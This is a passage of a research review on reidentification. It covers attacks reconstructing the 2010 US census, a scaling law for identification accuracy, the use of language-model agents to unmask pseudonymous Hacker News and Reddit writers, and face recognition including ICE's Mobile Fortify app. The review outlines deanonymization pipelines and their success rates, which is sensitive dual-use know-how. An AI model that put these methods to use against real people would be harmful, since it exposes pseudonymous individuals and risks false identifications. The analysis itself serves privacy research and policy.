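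That is good evidence that removing details works against a searcher who relies on those details. It is weaker evidence about searchers in general, because the review could count only published attacks, and intelligence agencies and data brokers have no reason to publish theirs. Narayanan and Felten (2014) also object in *No Silver Bullet* that estimates of safety assume an unrealistically limited searcher. Rocher and colleagues point to later failures. In 2016, for example, Australia's health department released supposedly anonymous medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers reidentified people in them six weeks later.

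### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau ran the most informative experiment, because it tried the same attack with two different sets of auxiliary data. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many of them described single blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which have only one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested the Bureau's assumption that such counts reveal less than individual records do.

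The team first turned the counts back into individual records. Each published count is a sum over the residents of a block, so the tables form a set of equations with the residents as the unknowns. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the tables show a single resident who is white, male, aged 25 to 29 and not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the team used commercial optimization software to find a set of residents consistent with all the tables. Using 34 sets of tables and grouping ages into 38 bands, they showed that 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one solution.

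The reconstructed records have no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to a file of named people. This attached a race and ethnicity to each name, which the team then checked against the confidential census answers. One run used a named file from four commercial data companies. The other used one drawn from the census responses themselves, to represent a searcher with excellent information. The table shows the share of people in each named file who were assigned the correct race and ethnicity. Its second row replaces the reconstruction with the confidential file from which the Bureau had calculated its tables. Even perfect reconstruction software could recover no more than that file.

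| Records linked to the names | Commercial named file | Census Bureau's named file |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from published tables | 23.9% | 75.5% |
| Confidential file behind the tables | 28.1% | 82.8% |

Replacing the commercial file with the Bureau's named file adds 52 to 55 percentage points, while perfect reconstruction would add only 4 to 7. The commercial file did badly because only 37% of its records matched the census on person, block, sex and age group, and no improvement in the reconstruction could fix the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of data, since the Bureau's file is a best case that no outsider had. However, Abowd and colleagues note that better outside data was available by 2020.

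Critics replied that much of this success was luck. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of the reconstructed people matched a real resident of their block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result.

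The later figures support them on this point. With the commercial file, guessing that each person had their block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that a correct guess of this kind is not an attack, because the Bureau intends its statistics to allow it.

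The Bureau answers that an inference violates someone's confidentiality only if it depends on that person's own census response. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identify as white, so a guess that a resident is white will probably be right whether or not she filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people for whom such guesses fail. Each differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, was the only resident of their sex and age group, and lived in a block where only one reconstruction fit the published tables. With the commercial file, 95.4% of the reconstruction's matches for this group were correct, compared with 3.3% when guessing the most common race and ethnicity and 20.9% when guessing in proportion to the block's makeup.

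This rules out chance as an explanation for that group, but an outsider could not expect 95.4% precision. That figure covers only commercial records that had the right person in the right block, and an outsider could not tell which records those were. Across the whole commercial file, only 41.2% of matches were correct. The group is also small, about 3.4 million people. The attack correctly identified 560,000 of them with the commercial file and 2.3 million with the Bureau's own, so better auxiliary data raised recall from 17% to 68%.

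Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. This is wrong for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits when ages are grouped into bands. A searcher can identify those blocks from the public tables alone. They make up 70% of blocks but tend to be small, and the objection is stronger for the other blocks, where about two thirds of Americans live. Even so, Abowd and colleagues calculate that at most 20.1% of all records could differ between one reconstruction and another.

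The remaining dispute is whether anyone would bother with such an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that the census contains little sensitive information and that much of it is easy to get elsewhere. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from census data. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an illustration and that a similar attack might reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, though they did not test this.

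For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a method that adds carefully measured random errors to published statistics. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, the attack's precision on the vulnerable group fell to about 22%, roughly the same as proportional guessing. A stronger version of the older protection, which moved half of all households to other places in the data, left precision at 76%. Ruggles and Van Riper say the errors added by differential privacy will significantly reduce the value of census data for research.

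### How accuracy falls as the pool grows

Most of these experiments covered far fewer people than a government or a large company could search. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, who had earlier produced the 15-attribute estimate, proposed a way to predict accuracy in larger pools in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025). They start with exact matching. If four people share the same details, a searcher who guesses among them has a 25% chance of finding the right one, so searching for each of the four yields one correct match on average. The same is true of a group of any size, so accuracy is the number of distinct combinations of details divided by the number of people. A pool of 1,000 people with 800 distinct combinations gives 80% accuracy.

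As the pool grows, newcomers are more likely to share a combination of details with someone already in it. How fast this happens depends on entropy, which is the average amount of information in the details, measured in bits, and on a second number that describes how unevenly people are distributed across combinations. If many people have rare combinations, accuracy falls slowly, because those people stay distinguishable even in a huge pool. If few do, accuracy can stay high at first and then drop sharply. By this law, a method that is 99% accurate among 100 people and 80% accurate among 1,000 would be about 21% accurate among 10,000.

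The popular rule of thumb that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, since 2^33 exceeds the world's population, would hold only if people were spread evenly across all combinations. With 40 bits, the predicted accuracy for the whole world ranges from 99% to 45%, depending on how uneven the distribution is.

To make a forecast, the researchers measure accuracy at several small pool sizes, fit the curve's two parameters to those measurements, and extend the curve to larger pools. They tested this method on 476 sets of results. The table gives the typical forecast error in percentage points.

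| Growth of the pool | Exact matching | Sets of apps, purchases or calls | Machine-learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

The forecasts are useful for a pool ten times larger and poor for one a thousand times larger, where random guesses were off by 29 to 35 points. Rocher and colleagues also extend their curves to 7.53 billion people. They predict that one face recognition system would still pick the right person 62% of the time, while a method that identifies authors by their writing style would fail for nearly everyone. The writing-style test had 500 authors, so that forecast is for a pool about 15 million times larger. The contrast between the two methods is more believable than either number, because the face system was already accurate in a pool of a million.

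The law also explains why an extra field or better software can seem much more valuable in one study than in another. When few people have rare combinations, a small gain in information can raise accuracy in a large population from almost zero to almost 100%, while the same gain in a pool of 100 might change nothing because accuracy was already near its maximum. A small test can therefore make an important improvement look worthless, or make two methods look equally good when only one would work on a city. The only way to find out is to test both methods at several pool sizes.

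## Linking pseudonymous accounts with language models

The Netflix attack worked on a table of films, ratings and dates. Most of what people leave online is ordinary writing posted under a pseudonym, and a scoring formula can't read it. To identify the person behind such an account, someone had to read the posts, notice the clues and look them up. Language models can now do that reading. Lermen and colleagues ran the most useful test of how much difference this makes, because they tried several kinds of software on the same accounts.

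### From posts to a match

Their method has four stages. The first, extraction, turns a user's posts into a short profile. A language model filters out remarks that reveal nothing about the user and lists details such as city, profession, hobbies, family and political views. The user stated some of these details, and the model infers others. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their writing. They also cite AutoProfiler, a system whose developers reported 85 to 92% accuracy at extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. Such a profile can be sensitive even if nobody attaches a name to it. But it doesn't supply the name, so AutoProfiler's developers still had to look people up on LinkedIn by hand.

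The second stage is search. Software converts each profile into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that EnsembleLink uses, and retrieves the profiles whose embeddings are nearest to the target's. The third stage is reasoning. A cheap model reads a shortlist of 100 candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the chosen pair. The last stage is calibration. Each match gets a confidence score, and the searcher accepts only matches that score above a threshold.

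The method can be scored only on accounts whose owners are known. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, web addresses and usernames from the Hacker News accounts but kept institutions, places, interests and the names of colleagues. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. For other tests, the team split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts.

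### Better software on the same accounts

The table shows the share of the 987 people whom each method found, with the threshold set so that 90%, 98% or 99% of its matches were correct. Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix formula | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
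| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Reasoning about the shortlist doubles recall at 90% precision and increases it tenfold at 99%. Greater reasoning effort adds no recall at 90% precision but adds 9 percentage points at 99%. The extra effort seems to help the model judge which matches are reliable more than it helps find new ones.

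The tenfold gain is less certain than the doubling. Embedding search's recall of 4.4% is only 43 people, and a single wrong match among 44 would put precision below 98%, so the figure depends on where the first mistake happened to fall. Even the best method's result at 99% precision is unstable. High-effort reasoning found 45.1% of people in the main analysis but 33.0% among the same 89,000 accounts in a separate analysis of pool size. At 90% precision, the two results differed by only one percentage point.

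The Netflix formula did very well on Netflix data but managed only 0.1% here. It needs structured data, so the team had to reduce each person to yes-or-no answers about 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers and schools. With those answers, the formula ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores could not separate those correct matches from the wrong ones.

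*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving the old formula and newer language models the same Netflix ratings. Each had to find a subscriber among 1,000, using a few of that person's ratings with errors added to the stars and dates. The table shows how often each succeeded, with the formula at the better of its two settings.

| Ratings known | Netflix formula | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
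|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Knowing four ratings instead of two raises the formula's success rate by 32 percentage points. Replacing the formula with GPT-5 adds 19 points when the searcher knows two ratings, but only 3 when the searcher knows four. Data and models are therefore substitutes here, whereas in the invented example at the start, each made the other more valuable. With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did worse than the formula, though its results varied widely between samples.

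Language models therefore add little to a good formula when there is enough data and it is already in a table. Their large advantage on Hacker News comes from turning prose into data that software can match.

### More writing, or less of it

Lermen and colleagues also measured how well linking works when there is more to match. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had written in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to link each user's two sets of film opinions. Both sets had to discuss at least one of the same films.

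| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Across all users, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high increased recall from 5.2% to 8.5%, a much smaller change than the difference between the table's top and bottom rows. But each row covers different people, and those who discuss ten films in both places probably also write longer and more distinctive comments, which may explain some of the difference in recall between rows.

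*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by removing text from the same documents. Wen and Li had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. Reviewers took out names and other direct identifiers. Models, most of them with web search, then tried to identify the person each interview described.

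On 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, the average success rate was 75.1%. A standard tool that masks the names of people, places and organizations changed 0.42% of the text and lowered the rate to 62.0%. Wen and Li also trained a small model on earlier successful attacks to mark the phrases that revealed people's identities. Deleting those phrases removed 2.64% of the text and lowered the rate to 35.1%, less than half the original rate, against the same attackers. This is good evidence that data matters, but also that it matters which data is deleted, since the most revealing phrases were often ordinary descriptions of a job or project that contained no names.

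### Larger pools and missing matches

In the LinkedIn test, enlarging the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 lowered recall at 90% precision by 13 points for the full method and by 21 points, from 47.6% to 26.6%, for embedding search alone. The full method's advantage therefore grew with the pool. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated these trends and predicted that the full method would find about 45% of people among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. The first prediction is for a pool 11 times larger than any they tested. The second is for a pool more than 1,000 times larger, and the scaling law described in the previous section did little better than random guessing when extrapolated that far.

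The test also assumed that every person had an account in the pool. A real searcher usually doesn't know this, and precision suffers when many of the people sought have no account to find. If a share π of them do, then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

where T is the share of people with an account whom the software matches correctly, F is the share of them whom it matches to the wrong account, and N is the share of people without an account whom it matches to anyone at all.

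Lermen and colleagues estimated these rates on Reddit, using 5,000 users whose other half was in the pool and 5,000 whose other half was not. They concluded that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The claim may be right, but the experiment is far too small to establish it. With T at 9% and π at 0.0001, 90% precision requires N to be about one in a million. Even if the software made no false matches among the 5,000 users without a match, N could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would make precision about 1.5%.

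### Searching the open web

In their other approach, the team gave an AI agent profiles stripped of direct identifiers and asked it to identify each person by searching the web rather than a fixed pool. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Running it cost $1 to $4 a profile, which works out to between $1.50 and $6 per correct name.

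These people were easier to find than most, because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names and may have been less careful about what they wrote. The same agent identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages for career advice. Many of their comments were too generic to identify anyone once the direct identifiers were removed. Lermen and colleagues say they cannot separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's.

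Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 provide a more realistic test, because the participants had not linked themselves to anything. The company had asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI, and removed identifying details from the transcripts. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI tools to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues then judged that their agent had named 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, and Ko and colleagues separately confirmed six identities. None of them had an official list of participants to check against.

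When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which partly explains the lower rate. The choice of interviews probably explains more of it, because the 33 scientists had described their past research, and a search engine can often find the resulting publications. A freelance artist or an office manager may have nothing comparable to find. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors.

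In the synthetic interviews, most failures happened because the model never found a page that named the target. When a search result contained the target's name, the models identified the right person 91.2% of the time, but even the most successful model retrieved such a result for only 53.3% of the interviews. A better model can find the right page more often, however. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased the share of interviews for which it retrieved the target's name from 26.6% to 43.1%, and its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 38.7%.

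*Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that language models could often identify the subjects of anonymized Wikipedia pages but did poorly on anonymized Swiss court decisions. One likely reason is that most people in court cases, unlike those with Wikipedia pages, have no public biography. The models tested are now more than three years old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

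A test from November 2026 is better evidence that anonymization can still work. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search records with rival search engines after removing identifying information. For *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) compiled public information about 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, then looked for their searches in a sample of the data. With help from Google's Gemini models, they reidentified 0.094% of these people, or fewer than one in 1,000.

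Ko and colleagues had much more success with search records that the internet company AOL released in 2006, naming 10 people from 40 search histories. AOL had grouped each user's searches under one number, and each of the 40 histories contained more than 200 searches. The Google data consists of short "mini-sessions", and Alphabet must remove searches containing names or other identifying terms that are too rare to be on an approved list. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because Ko and colleagues picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, while d'Entremont and colleagues did not know whether their targets were in the data. Still, it is much harder to identify someone from a few searches than from hundreds, and a better model cannot reconstruct a person's search history if nothing in the searches links them to each other.

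The Google test has other limits. Alphabet supplied the computer system, which had no internet access, and checked the matches. An ethics board barred the team from looking for friends and family, who would be easier for a searcher to recognize.

### When the model already knows the writer

Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorized some of the accounts. They note that more reasoning improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain, but they suspect that most models were trained on data from Hacker News and Reddit. Later studies suggest that memorization matters a great deal. In Wen and Li's tests, three models named 15 to 28% of the people without web search, while the best models named 47 to 48% with it.

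The strongest result comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or other samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%. Fable 5.2 also named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, although the organizers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities.

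The models had not memorized these texts, because the conference reviews were private and the Reddit comments were newer than the models' training data. But the models could have learned about the writers from their other work. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year, 13% of comments by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% of comments by people with more than 500.

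This makes it harder to separate data from models. In the first section, data meant the records a searcher can reach, but a model trained on years of Reddit posts contains some of that information itself. Someone who upgrades from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 may be getting better reasoning, more data about Reddit users or both. Outsiders cannot inspect either model's training data, so they cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement from 17% to 31%. People also cannot fully protect themselves by deleting old posts, because models already trained on those posts keep what they have learned.

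Changing the reasoning effort of a single model gives a cleaner comparison, because its memory stays the same. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with various Reddit accounts, then tested it on comments from those accounts. For accounts it rated very familiar, accuracy was 88% at low effort and 89% at maximum effort. For those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, although there were only 19 such accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose from zero to 8%. More reasoning can therefore help when the model has a faint memory of an account, but it rarely makes up for having no information about the writer.

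Outside data helps too, even when it contains none of the person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and tested it again on 2,000 of the reviews. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

### The protection that effort used to give

Lermen and colleagues' view that language models mostly save labor rests on an estimate of how long a person would need, because they did not ask investigators to try the same profiles. Earlier tests described by d'Entremont and colleagues suggest that the estimate is reasonable. In one, researchers working for Britain's statistics office tried to identify 50 people in an anonymized survey. They searched the web for about three hours per person, spending more time on the most visible targets, and correctly matched 6.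 When the same researchers added commercial data, which cost about £13 per person across the project, their correct matches doubled to 12.

The claim that models only save labor fits the web-searching agent better than it fits Fable 5.2. An investigator could follow the agent's steps by hand, but nobody could name a stranger from one Reddit comment without looking anything up. A regular member of a small forum might recognize another member's writing, and Fable 5.2 may have a similar ability across thousands of forums. Its accuracy varied widely, however. It identified the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology.

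Whichever description is right, the lower cost removes a protection that privacy researchers call practical obscurity. Most pseudonymous users were safe because identifying them would have taken hours and they weren't important enough to justify it, not because of law or good anonymization. Cheap searches of whole forums could also bring many innocent people under suspicion. At the agent's error rate on Hacker News, a search of 100,000 accounts would produce about 7,400 wrong identifications.

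The cost of identifying someone still depends on the data. The Hacker News agent cost at most $6 per correct name, while d'Entremont and colleagues spent an average of three hours and €105 on each verified match in Google's anonymized searches, not counting the cost of running Gemini or Google's time checking the answers. They thought even that was too little to deter a determined attacker.

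## Face recognition: better algorithms and larger photo collections

People can post less online or write under another name, but most cannot hide their faces in public. Model improvement is also best documented in face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested developers' software since at least 2010, using photographs the developers never see.

### From a photo to a name

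Face recognition software finds the face in a photo, turns it to a standard position and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Two photos of one person should produce similar templates even if the lighting or the haircut differs. A formula compares two templates and gives a similarity score. Developers use different scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others into the thousands, but the score is not a probability on any of them.

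At a passport gate, the software compares the traveler with a single photo to check a claimed identity. A search has no claimed identity, so the software usually compares the face with every photo in the gallery. This is much harder, because every stranger in the gallery has to get a low score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* defines two error rates for searches. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody anyway. Because the miss rate excludes people who are not in the gallery, a rate of 1% means only that the software finds 99% of the people who are in it.

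The operator chooses a threshold, and the software returns only photos that score above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Police investigators have traditionally used no threshold, and their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as eight, for a person to review. With a good photo, this rarely misses anyone in the gallery. But if the suspect isn't in the gallery, all eight faces belong to other people, so the false alarm rate is 100%.

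### How much the software improved

Between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software became 20 times better at finding a matching photo, according to NIST, which evaluated 127 algorithms from 39 developers. The main dataset in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. The engineering magazine Machine Design reports that 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. It doesn't give a false alarm rate, so these figures don't show how many strangers the software would have returned at the same setting.

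A later comparison, in *NIST Symposium* by Grother, Ngan and Watson, does hold the false alarm rate fixed. It follows the algorithms of one American developer, Rank One Computing (now ROC), on a gallery of 1.6 million. With false alarms in 1% of searches, ROC's 2018 algorithm missed 31% of the people it should have found, and its 2023 algorithm missed less than 0.3%. This hundredfold improvement in five years may overstate the progress of the whole industry, because ROC probably started behind the leading developers.

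Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, illustrates the change with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm that the Japanese company NEC submitted in 2014 gave the pair a similarity score that 0.2% of pairs of different people would also reach. In a gallery of 12 million other people, about 24,000 would match one photo of Lennon at least as well as his other photo did. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people would reach, so fewer than six people in the same gallery would match as well.

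Recent results leave little room for improvement on good photos. In February 2023, an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of searches in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.15% for NEC and 0.11% for the Slovak company Innovatrics, whose algorithm produced false alarms in one search in 1,000.

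Progress since then has come mainly on harder photos. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) found that in NIST's one-to-one tests, accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years, while errors in matching visa photos to border photos had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm ranked first on the 12-million gallery and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry. The company was describing its own results, but NIST ran the tests.

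The remaining errors involve very poor photos, injuries, children and pictures taken many years apart. In 2019, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, an American face search company, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photo was taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. An agency could reduce this error by using more recent photos or a better algorithm, since other developers' algorithms did much better on the same photos.

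Grother also ran an informal test, adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Modern algorithms ranked the portrait first when he searched with photos of himself in sunglasses, in deep shadow and in full profile. They missed it with at least one other photo, and only one algorithm found it with another, ranking it 15th. The test covers one man, but it suggests that people can no longer count on a bad camera angle to prevent identification.

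### False matches in larger galleries

If a fraction f of comparisons between strangers produce a false match, a search of N photos produces N × f false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The table uses two values of f. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face.

| Photos in the gallery | False matches at 1 in a million | Chance of at least one | False matches at 1 in a billion | Chance of at least one |
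|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 100% | 1 | 63% |

A rate that works well for unlocking a phone is therefore useless for searching a national photo collection. But the formula assumes that the software compares the face with each photo separately. NIST notes that some search algorithms adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, or use an index that avoids most of the comparisons, so their false alarm rates may stay flat as the gallery grows. The table overstates false alarm rates for those algorithms, and only a test on a large gallery can show by how much.

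Even a small gallery can produce many false alarms if most of the people searched are not in it. Suppose a stadium checks 50,000 visitors against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and ten of the visitors are on the list. At one false match per million comparisons, the system raises about 500 false alarms, so even if it finds all ten people, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. If better software cuts the rate to one per billion, the system finds the same ten people but averages one false alarm every two games, and about 95% of its alarms are correct.

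Other data can also reduce false matches by narrowing the set of photos searched. An airport gate needs to search only the few hundred people booked on a flight. At one false match per million comparisons, a stranger would match one of 300 passengers about 0.03% of the time. An officer who photographs somebody on the street has no such list to narrow the search.

False matches are also much more common for some groups. NIST tested algorithms on a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions, with the threshold set so that 0.2% of searches for East European women produced a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but adjusting for this still leaves a gap of about 60 times. Another algorithm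 kept every group within three times the rate for East European women.

These differences in false matches persist even with excellent photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says they can arise when developers train software on too few pictures of a group. Misses vary less between groups, by a factor of about three according to Grother and colleagues, who attribute the gap largely to photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. An agency can therefore reduce false matches by choosing a different algorithm, but it may need better cameras to reduce misses.

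### Who is in the gallery

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if several conditions hold, including that the algorithm is a recent, leading one and that the person's photo is in the database. Better software helps with the first of these two conditions but not the second, because even an error-free algorithm cannot name a person whose photo nobody has collected.

Clearview AI's business depends on its large photo collection. *Mobile Fortify*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, contrasts government systems, which search official photos, with Clearview's, which searches images from public social media. Clearview can therefore name people who have never been arrested or applied for a visa, as long as they or their friends have posted pictures of them. NIST has tested Clearview's algorithm and its competitors' on the same galleries, but those tests don't measure how many people Clearview's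 own collection covers.

Clearview also handles thresholds differently from traditional police systems. In Grother's example, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the investigator can then lower the threshold to 42 and receive two leads. The initial threshold prevents some false matches when the suspect isn't in the database, but an investigator who keeps lowering it will eventually get a lead anyway.

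The US government's photo collection includes many people who gave their photos for other purposes. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) search it with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. CBP developed the app, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025). Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app uses NEC's technology and that CBP's systems do the matching. According to an official privacy analysis from February 2025, recounted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which also checks the faces of departing air passengers. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search IDENT, the main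 biometric database of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, lists more sources, including photos from trusted-traveler programs such as Global Entry, which people join to pass through airports faster. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, based on the app's user manuals, also lists databases from the State Department and state law enforcement.

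Reports of the collection's size differ, partly because they count different things. The manuals describe a search of 200 million images. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found in federal records that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. IDENT holds biometric records on over 270 million people, according to beSpacific's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets*. The number of images is a poor measure of how many people the collection covers, since a frequent traveler may appear in dozens while another person appears in none. Extra images of the same traveler still have some value because one may be recent.

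A collection of this size is practical to search. ROC says its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. If search time grew in proportion to the number of records, the same equipment would search 1.2 billion in less than two and a half minutes, and a hundred such machines could do it in 1.45 seconds.

According to the manuals, after a match the app shows the officer the person's name, birth date and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. EPIC describes a "Super Query" that also retrieves data on vehicles, addresses and phones. The face thus serves as an identity number that the person always carries and that links records agencies compiled separately. Without the joined records, the officer would get a name but might not learn whether there were grounds to detain the person.

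ICE can also increase its reach by giving its face-scanning app to more police, without changing the photo collection or the algorithm. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give the app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) gives the number as over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and the size of the database as 250 million images or records. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access by June 2026.

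Arrest totals don't measure how much a face recognition app contributes. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, say Mobile Fortify played an integral role in an immigration operation in Minnesota that led to 4,000 arrests, as estimated by the city of Minneapolis. But the government also sent thousands of agents there, and the estimate doesn't separate the arrests that depended on a face match from the rest.

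### Mistaken identifications

No one has published a measurement of how often Mobile Fortify names the wrong person, and one would be hard to obtain. As Grother and colleagues point out, people who test a working system don't know who is an impostor and may never find out. NIST's results are only a rough guide, because its largest collections consist of mugshots, visa photos and border photos. An officer's photo of an unwilling person on a dark street may be much worse.

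Mistakes in police investigations are better documented. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after face searches wrongly matched them to pictures of suspects. Grother repeated the search in Parks's case with 16 algorithms and a gallery of 12 million that included Parks. Ten ranked him first with a high score, five ranked him first with a weak score, and one ranked him eighth with a weak score. Upgrading to one of the ten would not have protected Parks, but using one of the other six might have, if the system's threshold was high enough to reject a weak match.

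Some people look too alike for any match threshold to be safe. When NIST searched a gallery of 12 million with a photo of the researcher Mei Ngan's sister, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population, are even harder to tell apart. A larger gallery is more likely to include a suspect's twin or sibling.

Human review catches fewer of these errors than one might expect. Grother says software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. Other evidence is a better check than a second look at the photo. According to EPIC, CBP does not treat a face match as proof of identity and consults official identity documents when there is a problem with a match. Officers can therefore use extra data to correct a model's mistake, provided they look at it before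 acting.

### Old and new algorithms, small and large galleries

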